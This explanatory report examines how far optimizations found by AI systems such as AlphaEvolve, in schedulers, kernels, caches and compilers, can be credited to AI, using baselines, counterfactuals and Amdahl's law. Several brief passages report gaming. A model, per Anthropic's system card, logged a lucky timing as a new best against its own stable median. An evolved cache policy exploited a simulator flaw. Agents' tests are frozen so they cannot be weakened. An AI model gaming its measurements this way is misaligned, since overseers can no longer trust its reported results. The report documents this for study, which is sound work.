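# AI-discovered optimizations inside AI developers, and what they show about AI's contribution to AI research

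## How an AI system's contribution can be isolated

Companies that build large AI models also use them to work on the code that trains the next model, the software that runs their data centers, and the design of their chips. They occasionally publish a figure for what one such effort achieved. The best-known figures come from Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement of a system in which language models write candidate programs and automatic tests select the good ones. One program the system found cut the training time of Gemini, Google's main family of language models, by 1%.

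The one percent improvement is small but unusually easy to attribute, because Google had both the old and the new code, knew which system had written the new code, and could time both. The contribution of a coding assistant is harder to isolate. A researcher at the same company might use one throughout the day to find a bug, draft a plotting script and explain an unfamiliar part of the codebase. She probably gets more done than she would have alone, but nobody knows how much more, because her day's work doesn't produce a single object that could be timed against an older version.

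The Google result is an *attributable optimization*, an improvement to a developer's own systems that can be traced to an AI system and whose effect has been measured against a known starting point. The researcher's day is an example of *everyday assistance*, meaning help with coding, debugging, analysis and writing that is spread over many people and tasks. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of such help from a July 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. One machine learning researcher there said that on well-chosen tasks, models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself.

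Those thousand environments are a borderline case. They are easy to count, but nobody knows how much they helped unless someone trains one model with them and another without, so they still belong with everyday assistance.

### Why anyone wants to know the AI's share

If a lab doubles its stock of chips, hires heavily and gives everyone a better coding agent in the same year, its models will probably improve faster, but the improvement curve alone won't show which change was responsible.

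This hardly matters for most business purposes, but it matters for safety. When AI speeds up AI development, it yields better AI, which speeds up development further. Hiring and chip purchases don't create this feedback loop. Developers' safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities that call for extra precautions, therefore include thresholds for this kind of speed-up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) counts a doubled rate of progress only if automation plausibly explains much of it, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a level for models whose use has substantially accelerated AI progress.

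In its April 2026 system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic explained why it looks for "AI-attributable acceleration" instead of using a threshold based on a lab's total pace of progress. More staff, better tools or more computing power would also trigger such a threshold. Anthropic still measures the total pace because, it argues, if progress hasn't sped up at all, AI can't be speeding it up.

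That argument works for acceleration but less well for contribution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that more automation may be needed just to keep the current pace. If the remaining improvements are getting harder to find, AI could be doing a good deal of the work without changing the trend.

Outsiders have little evidence besides attributable optimizations. The most informative records, such as internal productivity figures and logs of code changes, stay inside the companies, and Toner and colleagues describe what the companies do release as patchy and voluntary. Companies that report an attributable optimization at least give a number and some account of how they got it. But they choose which ones to publish, and they are unlikely to announce a search that found nothing.

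### Training runs, kernels and schedulers

Most of the published cases concern a few pieces of machinery.

A *training run* is the process that produces a model. The model starts as a huge collection of more or less random numbers. For weeks or months, large numbers of chips repeatedly have the model predict what comes next in text and other data, compare the prediction with the actual data, and adjust the numbers to reduce the error. Chip time accounts for most of the cost, so even a 1% saving matters to a company.

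Nearly all of that work consists of multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. A *kernel* is a small program that carries out one such operation on a chip. The grids are usually too big for the chip's fast memory, so the kernel cuts them into tiles and handles the tiles in turn. The tiles must be small enough to fit in that memory but large enough that the chip doesn't spend its time moving data when it could be calculating. The best size depends on the shape of the grids and on details of the hardware. In *AlphaEvolve*, the white paper behind Google's announcement, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe writing good rules for choosing the size by hand as a major bottleneck for engineers.

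A *data-center scheduler* decides which machine runs which job. Each job needs some processor time and some memory, and a machine can run out of memory while half its processors sit idle. Engineers call these idle resources stranded because no further job can use them. A scheduler that matches jobs to machines better leaves fewer resources stranded, so the company gains capacity without buying more machines.

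### Five questions to put to each case

The same headline figure can stand for a large contribution by an AI system or for almost none. Five questions help to tell which:

1. Did the idea come from the AI system?
2. What was the baseline?
3. How did the developer measure the effect?
4. Did the developer put the result to use?
5. Would people or ordinary tools have found it anyway, and how much later?

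The idea behind an optimization rarely comes entirely from the AI system or entirely from people. An AlphaEvolve user has to supply a working program, mark the parts that the system may change, and write an *evaluator*, an automatic test that scores each candidate program. Language models then propose edits, the evaluator runs the edited programs, and the better ones go into a database from which the system draws examples for its next round of proposals. Novikov and colleagues summarize this by saying that the human defines the "What?" and the system works out the "How?".

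The human part can take longer than that suggests. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics who worked for many months to uncover the hidden constraints and the scoring that would steer the system toward valid solutions. So an AI system may have written every line of a winning program while people decided that the problem was worth working on and defined what counted as better. This distinction matters for the pace of research. Toner and colleagues roughly divide the work of AI labs into engineers' tasks, including finding efficiency gains, and scientists' tasks, such as forming hypotheses and deciding which ideas deserve computing time. Almost all the optimizations that can be attributed to AI fall under engineers' tasks.

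The *baseline* is the earlier code, design or method against which a developer measures an improvement. A weak baseline can make ordinary work look impressive. The kernel behind the Gemini result ran 23% faster than a version that Google's experts had designed, while in one of Anthropic's automated tests, Claude Mythos Preview made a kernel task run about 399 times faster. The gap is mainly due to the starting code, though Mythos Preview was also the later and stronger system. On Anthropic's own scale for that test, a 300-fold speed-up corresponds to about 40 hours of human work, so the starting code left a lot of room for improvement. The most informative baseline is whatever the company was already running, because it would have kept running that without the improvement.

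Random variation in running times can also be mistaken for improvement, because someone who repeats a trial often enough will eventually get a flattering result. Anthropic's system card describes Mythos Preview doing this. After finishing an optimization task, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly with identical code, and logged 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although its own notes gave a stable median near 7.58. The apparent 1.4% gain came from luck alone. A developer can guard against this by reporting averages over many runs, and against overfitting by testing on cases that the search never saw. But even a careful measurement of one component doesn't show how much the whole process gained.

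### From a part to the whole: Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl gave his name to the rule that connects the two. Suppose that one part of a process takes a fraction *f* of the total time, and that someone speeds this part up by a factor *s*, where *s* is the old running time divided by the new one. The part used to take *f* and now takes *f*/*s*. The rest still takes 1 − *f*. The share of the total time saved is therefore

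*f* − *f*/*s* = *f*(1 − 1/*s*).

In a hypothetical 100-day training run, one kernel accounts for 20 days, so *f* is 0.2. An AI system finds a version of the kernel that runs 25% faster, so *s* is 1.25. The kernel then needs 20/1.25 = 16 days, and the run finishes in 96 days. This 4% saving matches the formula, which gives 0.2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.04.

In this example, the kernel is 25% faster but takes only 20% less time, because speed and time are reciprocals. The whole run takes only 4% less time, because the other 80 days haven't changed. Doubling the kernel's speed would save 10 days, and no improvement to the kernel could save more than the 20 days it originally took. A reader who knows the kernel's speed-up and the saving for the whole run can also use the formula to work out how much of the run the kernel took up, even if the company never disclosed it.

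The rule assumes that the parts run one after another. On real chips some of them overlap, and a kernel that finishes early may just wait for data from another machine. That is a good reason to prefer a measured *end-to-end effect*, the change in the whole process, to one calculated from a part.

Amdahl's law also applies to people's work. Toner and colleagues use it in one of their scenarios for how automated AI research might develop, in which AI takes over writing code and running experiments but can't come up with new research programs or operate data centers. The tasks AI can't do then limit the pace of progress, however fast the automated ones become.

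### Use, and what would have happened anyway

A better program saves nothing until it is used. It may go unused because it works only for one model on one type of chip, or because engineers don't trust code they can't follow. The AlphaEvolve white paper states that the improved matrix kernel went into production. It also reports a 32% speed-up of another kernel, which handles a language model's attention mechanism, but mentions only the potential to build such changes into existing tools.

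The hardest of the five questions is about the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened, and when, without the AI system. Google more or less answered it in one case. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming chip, and Novikov and colleagues report that the ordinary design software caught the same redundancy on its own at a later step. Finding it earlier has some value, but the saving would have come anyway. In the attention kernel, however, AlphaEvolve edited compiler-generated code that, according to Google DeepMind, human engineers don't usually touch, so perhaps nobody would have looked there for years.

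Most cases presumably fall between those two, and the credit the AI system deserves then depends on how much later people would have found the same optimization. If an engineer would have found the faster kernel in the invented example a year later, the AI system's contribution is the four days saved on each run during that year. Savings on later runs don't count, although a headline percentage is easily read as including them.

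Nobody can observe this delay, and even the companies' estimates of the human effort involved are loose. In its announcement, Google DeepMind said that AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimize kernels from "weeks of expert effort" to days. The white paper from the same week gives the reduction as from "several months of dedicated engineering effort", also to days. Neither figure includes the time before an engineer would have been free to start, which at a busy company could well be the longest part of the wait.

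Almost all of these questions are hard to answer when AI helps with everyday research. A researcher's afternoon of work has no earlier version to serve as a baseline, and she may not remember by evening which ideas were hers. A company can instead run an experiment. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose giving the same research tasks to people alone, to AI systems alone and to people working with AI. The group without AI provides an estimate of what would have happened without it. They rate the approach as only moderately feasible, since skilled participants are expensive and the results depend on the participants' expertise and the choice of tasks.

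Asking staff is much easier but considerably less reliable. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) draws on the nonprofit's earlier randomized trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity. Those trials left METR, which evaluates AI models, skeptical that people can judge AI's effect on their own work.

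## AlphaEvolve and the scheduling of Google's data centers

AlphaEvolve improves programs through rounds of edits and automatic tests. It grew out of FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system that could rewrite only one function of ten or twenty lines and needed millions of suggestions from small models. According to Google DeepMind's white paper, AlphaEvolve can rewrite hundreds of lines in any programming language and needs only thousands of suggestions, from much stronger models.

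### How the search works

People first choose the problem. In VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, the researcher Alexander Novikov said his team looks for critical parts of Google's systems where a speed-up would have a large impact, and sticks to problems where a computer can check and score any proposed solution. An engineer then supplies the marked-up starting program and the evaluator. The code to be improved can be as crude as a one-line function that always returns the same number, and the evaluator can return several scores.

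From there, a loop runs mostly by itself:

1. AlphaEvolve takes a program from its database, adds a few others as inspiration, and puts them all into a prompt along with their scores. People supply the instructions and any background material, such as equations or research papers.
2. A Gemini model proposes an edit, usually in the form of a passage to remove and a passage to put in its place. People choose the models. The white paper describes a pair: Gemini 2.0 Flash is quick and contributes many ideas, while Gemini 2.0 Pro contributes fewer but better ones.
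3. AlphaEvolve applies the edit and runs the evaluator. People can arrange the tests from easy to hard, so that faulty programs fail before they use up much computing time.
4. The new program goes into the database with its scores. People have no part in this step. AlphaEvolve keeps a varied stock of programs, because a search that only ever built on the current leader could get stuck on one idea.

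When the search ends, people check the winning program and decide whether to use it. The software company JetBrains, an early customer, said, "Engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision" (InfoQ, *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service*, 2026).

Google DeepMind removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time on two mathematical problems to find out which ones matter. Results got worse on both problems when the models received the same starting program every time, which means that much of the benefit comes from building on earlier improvements. The team also tried using only a small model on one of the problems, and results got worse there too.

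The evaluator matters at least as much as the language model. InfoQ quotes a practitioner who had studied the published results and thought the language models got too much attention, when nearly all of the successes depended on a very well designed search environment. An incomplete evaluator can also mislead the search. For example, if it measures speed and its correctness tests have a gap, the search will tend to find fast programs with errors that the tests miss.

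### Stranded memory and a six-line formula

Google's data-center scheduler is called Borg. *LAVA* (2024), a paper about how Google places its cloud customers' virtual machines, describes Borg's procedure. When a request arrives, Borg first rules out every machine that lacks room or doesn't meet a fixed requirement. It then scores the remaining machines on several goals, such as spreading tasks out so that one failure doesn't take down all of them. Tight packing ranks near the bottom of these goals, so improving it doesn't undermine the others.

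An invented example shows why packing is tricky. Machine A has 8 free processor cores and 64 GB of free memory, and machine B has 8 free cores but only 16 GB. Four jobs arrive one after another. The first two need 4 cores and 8 GB each, and the last two need 4 cores and 32 GB each.

Suppose the scheduler sends each job to the machine with the most free memory. Both small-memory jobs then go to A, where they take all 8 cores but only 16 GB of memory. A's other 48 GB is stranded, because no job can use it without a core. B has free cores but too little memory for either of the large-memory jobs. Together, the two machines have 8 free cores and 64 GB of free memory, exactly what the two waiting jobs need, but neither job can start.

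If the scheduler had put the first two jobs on B, they would have filled it, and the other two would have filled A. But the scheduler has to place the first job without information about the jobs that will follow.

AlphaEvolve's contribution was a new formula for scoring the machines. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory. The score is

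−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*),

and a higher score is better. The two ratios add up to 2 when *c* and *m* are equal and to more than 2 when they differ. A machine therefore loses points if the job would use up one resource much faster than the other. The plain *c* and *m* terms take points off machines that the job would nearly fill, so between two machines that match the job's shape equally well, the emptier one wins.

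In the example, the first job would take half of A's free cores but only an eighth of its free memory, so A's score is −(0.5 + 0.125 + 0.25 + 4) = −4.875. The job would take half of each on B, which gives B a better score of −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3, so the job goes to B. The second job would take everything B has left. B's score is now −4, still better than A's −4.875, so this job also goes to B. A stays free for the two large-memory jobs, and all four jobs run.

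The formula is a rule of thumb and won't always work equally well. Google DeepMind describes it as tailored to Google's own workloads and machines, so another company with a different mix of jobs might gain less from it or nothing.

### The five questions applied to the 0.7%

Google DeepMind reports that this formula recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's computing resources that would otherwise be stranded.

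The idea came from both people and AlphaEvolve. Google's engineers decided to change the scoring function, reduced the problem to two resources, and built the evaluator, a simulator of Google's data centers that replays historical snapshots of jobs and machines. The goal was older than AlphaEvolve. *A Taxonomy of Schedulers* (2025) reports that Borg originally used a variation of an existing scoring method, and that by 2015 its engineers had moved to a hybrid aimed at reducing gaps in resource use. AlphaEvolve came up with the new formula, but the project still took a good deal of human work. The acknowledgments in Google DeepMind's white paper name five people who co-led the scheduling project and three more who made significant contributions.

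Google compared AlphaEvolve's scoring function with a strong baseline, the function it was already running. The search also started from that function, although people often start AlphaEvolve on something simple, and *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes the usual initial program as naive. The white paper prints only the new function, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison or judge how good the old one was. *LAVA* mentions a Borg packing algorithm called Waste Minimization, which takes processors, memory and solid-state storage into account, but Google DeepMind doesn't say whether AlphaEvolve's formula replaced it.

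Google first compared AlphaEvolve's candidates on the historical snapshots, then tested the best one on recent data the search had not seen, where it again beat the production function. After the rollout, measurements across the whole fleet agreed with the simulator. That agreement is probably the best evidence for the figure, since a simulator can easily leave out something that matters in a real data center.

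Google DeepMind doesn't say how the team made the final measurement, and it gives an average without a range. On any given day Google can see how much capacity the new formula strands, but not how much the old one would have stranded with the same jobs. To estimate that, the team could have left some machines on the old formula as a control group, compared the weeks before and after the change, or replayed the day's jobs in the simulator. A control group would be much more convincing than a before-and-after comparison, because the mix of jobs changes all the time.

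According to Google DeepMind's May 2025 announcement, the formula had been in production for over a year. It dates from spring 2024 or earlier and came from an early version of AlphaEvolve, so it is poor evidence about what current systems can do.

The formula was easy to adopt for two reasons. First, it only ranks machines that Borg has already approved for the job, so a bad formula could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine unable to run it. Second, engineers can read the formula and work out by hand why a job landed where it did. Google had also considered deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which placements earn a high reward. Such a network stores its policy in a large set of numbers, so engineers would have no readable code to check when it placed jobs badly. Google DeepMind says the formula also performed better than the learned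 approach, so the company didn't have to give up any capacity to get readable code.

Google was also exploring a rival approach, which suggests that it would have kept working on the problem without AlphaEvolve and might have deployed a learned policy or another hand-written formula. The winning formula has only four terms, so an older kind of program search might also have found it. The white paper notes that evolutionary methods without language models have succeeded on scheduling problems. But Borg's engineers had been trying to reduce stranded resources since at least 2015, with a large financial incentive, and the function they were running in 2024 still left 0.7% to be recovered. Without AlphaEvolve, a delay of a few years seems plausible, but so does a delay of a few months, if people hadn't given the function much attention for a while.

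All of this evidence comes from Google. Many accounts have repeated the figure since 2025, but none adds a new measurement. VentureBeat took it from the company. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025), which offered the system to selected customers, listed it under "Proven impact at Google". *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (Beyer, 2026) announced that the system was available to every Google Cloud customer from July 2026. Google therefore has a commercial reason to publicize AlphaEvolve's successes, which is some reason to suspect that less successful projects went unreported. It is little reason to doubt the number itself, because Google published the formula and described the tests, and 0.7% would be a modest figure to invent.

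### What 0.7% does and doesn't mean

In a fleet of 100,000 identical machines, recovering 0.7% of the computing capacity would be like getting 700 more machines without buying them. Google can run more jobs on the same hardware if it has jobs waiting.

No individual job runs faster as a result. The 0.7% figure also doesn't show what share of the stranded resources AlphaEvolve's formula recovered, because Google hasn't said how much was stranded before. The formula recovered a tenth of them if the total was 7%, or about a third if it was 2%. It's also unclear how Google combined processors and memory into one percentage, and different ways of weighting them would give different figures.

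In addition to the waste from stranding, jobs can reserve capacity that they never use. *A Taxonomy of Schedulers* cites research in which users overestimated their needs in more than 90% of cases. AlphaEvolve's formula takes each job's stated requirements as given, so it can't reduce this waste.

The formula raised the efficiency of Google's data centers once, and Google has had the same benefit ever since. The word "continuously" in Google's description means that the savings persist, not that they keep growing.

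The 0.7% refers to all of Google's computing, which is its most important limitation as evidence of AI's contribution to AI research. The fleet also serves search results, videos and cloud customers, and the formula has terms for processors and memory but none for the specialized chips that train AI models. Google doesn't say how much of the recovered capacity went to AI research. The faster kernel for training Gemini, which Google announced at the same time, is much more directly connected to AI research.

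### Caches, databases and smaller programs

In May 2026 Google DeepMind published an update on AlphaEvolve's first year, with three new results for its computing infrastructure. The update describes each result in a sentence or two, and doesn't clearly state both the baseline and the deployment for any of them. Research papers by Google staff supply much of the missing information for two of the results.

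#### Cache replacement

A cache is a small, fast memory close to the processor. When it is full, the chip has to discard something to make room, and a *replacement policy* determines what. Google DeepMind says that AlphaEvolve helped find more efficient policies in two days, where people had needed months.

This almost certainly refers to *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which used AlphaEvolve to write cache replacement policies for a simulated processor and tested them on publicly available records of programs running at Google. The best policy took two days to evolve. With it, the processor completed 8.2% more instructions per clock cycle than with the simple policy of discarding whatever has gone unused for longest. SHiP, the best existing policy on these programs, gave a 2.9% gain over the same baseline. *ArchAgent* reports the difference as a 5.3% improvement.

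The baseline is clear, but it was fairly easy to beat. Researchers had tuned their policies mainly on SPEC 2006, an older set of test programs. Mockingjay, the leading policy on those tests, was 9.5% slower than the simple policy on Google's programs. When Gupta and colleagues ran their system on SPEC 2006, where people had competed for years, it took 18 days to beat Mockingjay by 0.9%. They note that earlier human-designed policies had won by similar margins.

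The comparison of two days with months is weaker than it sounds. Gupta and colleagues wrote that designing a policy by hand for such programs *would* require months of effort, but Google DeepMind's update described that effort as "previously required". No team seems to have spent those months on this particular problem. The two days also cover only the search. People had to build the test setup beforehand and check afterward that the policies could work in real hardware. Gupta and colleagues had better information for SPEC 2006, because they asked the designers of earlier policies how long the work had taken. From the answers, they estimate that their system was three to five times as fast as people, which is a good result but a far smaller ratio than months to days.

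One early policy shows why the checking was necessary. It appeared to beat Mockingjay by 3 to 4%, but it had exploited a flaw in the simulator. When the policy did not store certain data in the cache, the simulator lost the data, whereas a real chip would have spent time writing it to main memory. The simulator had a check against this, but the compiler removed it when the team turned on the settings that made simulations run faster.

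Neither Google DeepMind nor Gupta and colleagues report that any chip uses the policies. *ArchAgent v2* (2026), a follow-up study from August, still describes the policies as models for the simulator. Using one in practice would require building it into a new processor.

#### Write amplification in Spanner

Spanner, Google's large distributed database, saves new data in sorted files and merges those files in the background so that it can search them quickly. Each merge writes old data to storage again. If a customer saves 1 GB and the database writes 10 GB in total, its *write amplification* is 10. Google DeepMind says that AlphaEvolve refined the rules for merging and reduced this ratio by 20%, which would lower it to 8 in this example.

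The update is the only evidence for this result. The baseline is presumably Spanner's previous merging rules, but Google DeepMind doesn't say so. It says AlphaEvolve "improved the efficiency of Google Spanner", which suggests a change to the live system, but it doesn't mention a rollout or describe the test conditions. A database can also easily reduce write amplification by merging less often, but it then has to search more files for each request and keeps outdated data for longer. Without figures for reading speed and storage space, the 20% reduction could be a real improvement or could come mostly at the expense of one or both.

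#### Software storage

The last result is a reduction of nearly 9% in the storage that programs themselves take up, through what Google DeepMind calls "insights for new compiler optimization strategies". InfoQ's summary mentions a 9% smaller "storage footprint" right after the Spanner result, so readers could mistake it for a reduction in the space the database needs for its data.

The likely source is *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026), which used AlphaEvolve to improve a compiler, the software that turns source code into a program a machine can run. A compiler often has to decide whether to replace a call to a function with a copy of the function's code. Copying usually makes a program longer, but if only one place in the program uses the function, the compiler can delete the original after copying it, and the program gets shorter. AlphaEvolve started from a rule that never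 copied anything and evolved one that made more than ten of Google's production programs 8.79% smaller on average than they are under the standard hand-written rule in LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler.

However, Google had already replaced the hand-written rule with a neural network for some of its products, including the mobile version of Chrome and the Android search app. In the same comparison, the network reduced program size by 8.52%. AlphaEvolve's rule would make the average program only about 0.3% smaller than the network did. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2025), the slides for an earlier talk on the project, describes the two as "on par". The network was also about two years old by then, and the team hadn't retrained it. The headline figure of nearly 9% is therefore accurate against the standard compiler, but it includes a saving that some of Google's products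 already had.

The new rule may still be worth having, for much the same reason as the scheduling formula. It is 143 lines of ordinary code that engineers can maintain like any other, whereas a neural network needs special support in the compiler. LLVM's own rule has 2,115 lines, although Chen and colleagues caution that an evolved rule that also had to consider speed might be longer. The slides describe the new code as ready for production, but neither they nor the paper reports that Google has deployed it. Google DeepMind's mention of "insights" doesn't make clear whether AlphaEvolve's code is in use or engineers wrote something based on it.

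Chen and colleagues also used the same method to try to make programs faster, but there LLVM's hand-written rule was much harder to beat. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search stalled at a rule 2.4% worse than LLVM's. With the newer Gemini 3 Pro, a search from scratch had still not beaten LLVM's rule after about a week. Gemini 3 Pro beat it, by 0.61%, only when the team started it from the best rule found in the earlier search.

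## AlphaEvolve and the code that trains and runs Gemini

Google trains Gemini on its own AI chips, called TPUs (tensor processing units). Its engineers write the training code in JAX, a Python library for numerical computing. A compiler called XLA normally turns this code into instructions for the chip, but for the heaviest operations engineers can write their own kernels in a JAX extension called Pallas. AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time came from speeding up one of these kernels, which multiplies matrices.

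### Why the best tile size varies

Suppose a chip has to multiply two matrices that each have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. To get one number in the result, it takes a row of the first matrix and a column of the second, multiplies them entry by entry, and adds up the products. The result contains a million numbers, so if the chip fetched the row and column from main memory every time, it would fetch 2 billion numbers.

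A kernel avoids most of this traffic by working on one tile of the result at a time. A tile of 100 by 100 needs only 100 rows and 100 columns, or 200,000 numbers, and the chip uses each number 100 times before discarding it. The result has 100 such tiles, so the total falls to 20 million. Tiles of 200 by 200 halve that total to 10 million.

Larger tiles take up more of the chip's fast memory, and even when they fit in it, they can add unnecessary arithmetic. If the matrices have 1,100 rows and columns, the kernel needs six tiles of 200 in each direction, and the last tile in each direction is half empty. A chip that processes the empty part like the rest does 19% more arithmetic than necessary. Tiles of 100 divide the matrices evenly but require moving much more data. The better choice depends on whether the chip spends more of its time waiting for data or doing arithmetic.

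According to Google DeepMind, the choice on a real TPU also depends on the memory needs of neighboring operations, any extra operations built into the kernel, and the quirks of the compiler.

Engineers usually choose a tile size in one of two ways. With *autotuning*, they time many tile sizes on the chip and keep the fastest, but they have to repeat this whenever the shape of the matrices changes, which interrupts research. Alternatively, they write a rule that immediately returns a tile size for any shape, but writing a good one takes detailed knowledge of both the kernel and the chip. Machine learning offered another option well before AlphaEvolve. *A Learned Performance Model for Tensor Processing Units* (2020) describes a model trained on measured running times to predict how long a kernel will take with each tile size.

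### How AlphaEvolve rewrote the rule

Experts had already designed a rule for the Gemini kernel, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better one using the same loop of edits and tests that it used for the data-center scheduler. This time the evaluator timed the kernel on real TPUs instead of using a simulator, so no candidate could score well because of a simulator's flaws.

Google DeepMind automatically collected realistic matrix shapes from the kernel's users. The team used half of them to guide the search and the other half to test the finished rule. Without this split, AlphaEvolve could have produced something close to a lookup table, with excellent tile sizes for the shapes it had seen and poor ones for the rest. The test is weaker evidence of how the rule would perform on future models, since both halves came from shapes in use at the time.

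Correctness was easy to guarantee because the tile size changes the order in which the chip does the arithmetic but not the mathematical result. A bad rule could therefore slow the kernel but not make it multiply incorrectly.

The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did, and Google put it into production. Google DeepMind doesn't make clear whether the average covers only the test shapes or all of them. It printed the scheduling formula but not this rule, so outsiders can't run the comparison themselves.

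The experts' rule is a strong baseline for everyday research, where shapes change often, but a weaker one for a full training run, where the same shapes recur for weeks or months. Engineers could autotune those shapes once, before the run starts. Google DeepMind doesn't compare AlphaEvolve's rule with autotuned tile sizes, so existing autotuning tools might have achieved part of the 1% saving.

The search also saved engineers time by replacing weeks or months of expert work with days of automated experiments. This saving may prove more valuable than the faster kernel, because new chips and model designs need new rules, and Google can run the search again each time. The days of experiments don't include the human work of setting up the project. The white paper's acknowledgments name one person who led the project, another who made significant contributions and two who gave advice, which is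 a smaller team than the scheduling project had.

### From a 23% faster kernel to a 1% shorter training run

By Amdahl's law, the 1% saving equals the kernel's original share of training time, *f*, multiplied by (1 − 1/1.23), so

*f* = 0.01 / (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.053.

The kernel therefore took up about 5.3% of Gemini's training time, or about 4.3% (0.01/0.23) if "23%" meant that the kernel took 23% less time.

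The wording supports the first reading. Google DeepMind calls the kernel's gain a "speedup" and the training gain a "reduction" in time, and its announcement also describes the kernel as sped up by 23%. Neither description defines "speedup", but the difference between the readings hardly matters, because the 1% is rounded. A true saving between 0.5% and 1.5% would round to 1%, so with a speedup of 1.23 times, the kernel's share of training time could be anything from 2.7% to 8%.

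The average speed-up is also uncertain evidence because Google DeepMind doesn't say whether it weighted the average by running time. Suppose one group of shapes takes up 90% of the kernel's time and runs 5% faster, while another takes up 10% and runs 41% faster. The simple average of the two speed-ups is 23%, but the kernel takes only about 7% less time overall. A 1% saving in training would then mean that the kernel had taken up around 14% of the run. Such uneven splits are realistic. In one dataset behind *A Learned Performance Model for Tensor Processing Units*, about half of the kernels ran for less than 5 microseconds and contributed almost nothing to the total running time.

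Training consists almost entirely of matrix multiplication, but this one kernel's estimated share of training time is only about 5%, presumably because other kernels and code compiled by XLA do most of the multiplying. If the 5.3% estimate is right, the faster kernel still takes up a little over 4% of the original training time, so further work on it could save at most that much.

It's also unclear whether anyone measured the 1% reduction. Google DeepMind calls it "corresponding", which could describe a measurement or a less reliable calculation from the kernel's share of training time. A measurement would have taken little compute, because training repeats nearly the same step many thousands of times and the team could have timed a few hundred steps with each rule.

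Large gains in individual kernels often shrink when measured across a whole model. *FastKernels* (2026), a benchmark built from 47 model designs, tested five AI agents and found speed-ups of up to 6.6x for individual kernels but at most 1.25x end to end. At one of the benchmark's higher levels, 37% of the agents' winning programs also broke when combined with the same agents' lower-level kernels.

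The 1% also reflects how good Gemini's training code already was. In its 2026 update, Google DeepMind reports that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Klarna's starting code had probably received much less expert attention than Gemini's, so it had more room for improvement.

### FlashAttention and compiler-generated code

AlphaEvolve's other kernel result concerns *inference*, running a finished model to answer requests. The kernel computes *attention*, the operation a language model uses to combine information from different parts of a text.

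For every pair of tokens (words or pieces of words), the model calculates a score for how relevant one is to the other. A function called softmax turns each token's scores into weights that add up to 1, and the model uses the weights to average information from the other tokens. The formula is

softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*)*V*,

where the matrices *Q* and *K* determine the scores, *V* holds the information to be averaged, and *d* is the number of columns in *Q*.

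For a text of 100,000 tokens, attention computes a table of 10 billion scores. Simple code writes the whole table to main memory and then reads it back, and the chip spends much of its time waiting. FlashAttention, which researchers published in 2022, works through the table in tiles and never stores all of it. Softmax makes this difficult because the weight for a score *x* is e^*x* divided by the sum of e^*x* over the whole row, so no weight is final until the chip has processed every score in the row. According to *AVO* (2026), FlashAttention solves this by keeping running totals of the sum and the weighted information, which it corrects as new tiles come in. *AutoKernel* (2026) reports that the original version made attention two to four times as fast.

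AlphaEvolve kept this method and changed the code that the compiler produced from it. XLA translates a program in several stages, each closer to the instructions that the chip will run. AlphaEvolve edited the intermediate versions, which XLA had already optimized heavily, for both the FlashAttention kernel and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs.

The kernel became 32% faster, though Google DeepMind's announcement gives the figure as "up to" 32.5%, and the surrounding code became 15% faster. If both figures are speed-ups, the two parts together take between 13% and 24% less time, depending on how the time was divided between them. The effect on the whole model's speed is unknown, because Google hasn't said how much of the model's running time these two parts take up.

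These edits could have changed the model's output, so they needed more checking than the tile sizes did. Google DeepMind compared every candidate with the original code on random inputs. Because random tests can miss errors that appear only in rare cases, human experts also confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The process therefore still included expert labor.

The result is weak evidence about Gemini. Google DeepMind says the team optimized one configuration of a "highly impactful" model that runs at scale on GPUs, the type of chip that most other AI companies use, but it doesn't name the model or report putting the code into production. In the announcement, it refers to "future savings", which suggests that there weren't any yet in May 2025.

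### MaxKernel, DuoDiscover and an overnight run

Google's newer systems write more of the kernel. With the Gemini kernel, AlphaEvolve changed only the rule for choosing tiles. *MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that plan, write, debug and time whole TPU kernels. The agents first write correctness tests, which the system then freezes so that the agents can't later make them easier to pass.

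The team tried the system with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 50 tasks. Without feedback from the compiler and the chip, the model produced a correct kernel for only 10 of them, even with 100 attempts at each. With feedback and five parallel runs per task, the agents solved all 50. The best kernels averaged a 1.62x speed-up over XLA's output, although 16 were no faster. The tests also accepted small numerical differences, which a new tile size would have caused to a lesser extent.

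On the eight tasks for which human experts had also written kernels, Wang and colleagues report average speed-ups over XLA of 2.69 times for the agents and 2.43 times for the experts, which puts the agents about 11% ahead. (Their introduction gives lower figures, 2.32 and 2.02, without explaining the difference.) Individual results vary widely. On one form of attention, the agents' speed-up was 6.74 times and the experts' was 2.41, but on a related form the agents' was 1.42 and the experts' was 4.65. On plain matrix multiplication, both were just 3% faster than XLA. The 23% gain on Gemini's kernel therefore can't be typical of matrix multiplication, and may be due in good part to the shapes and extra operations that the kernel had to handle.

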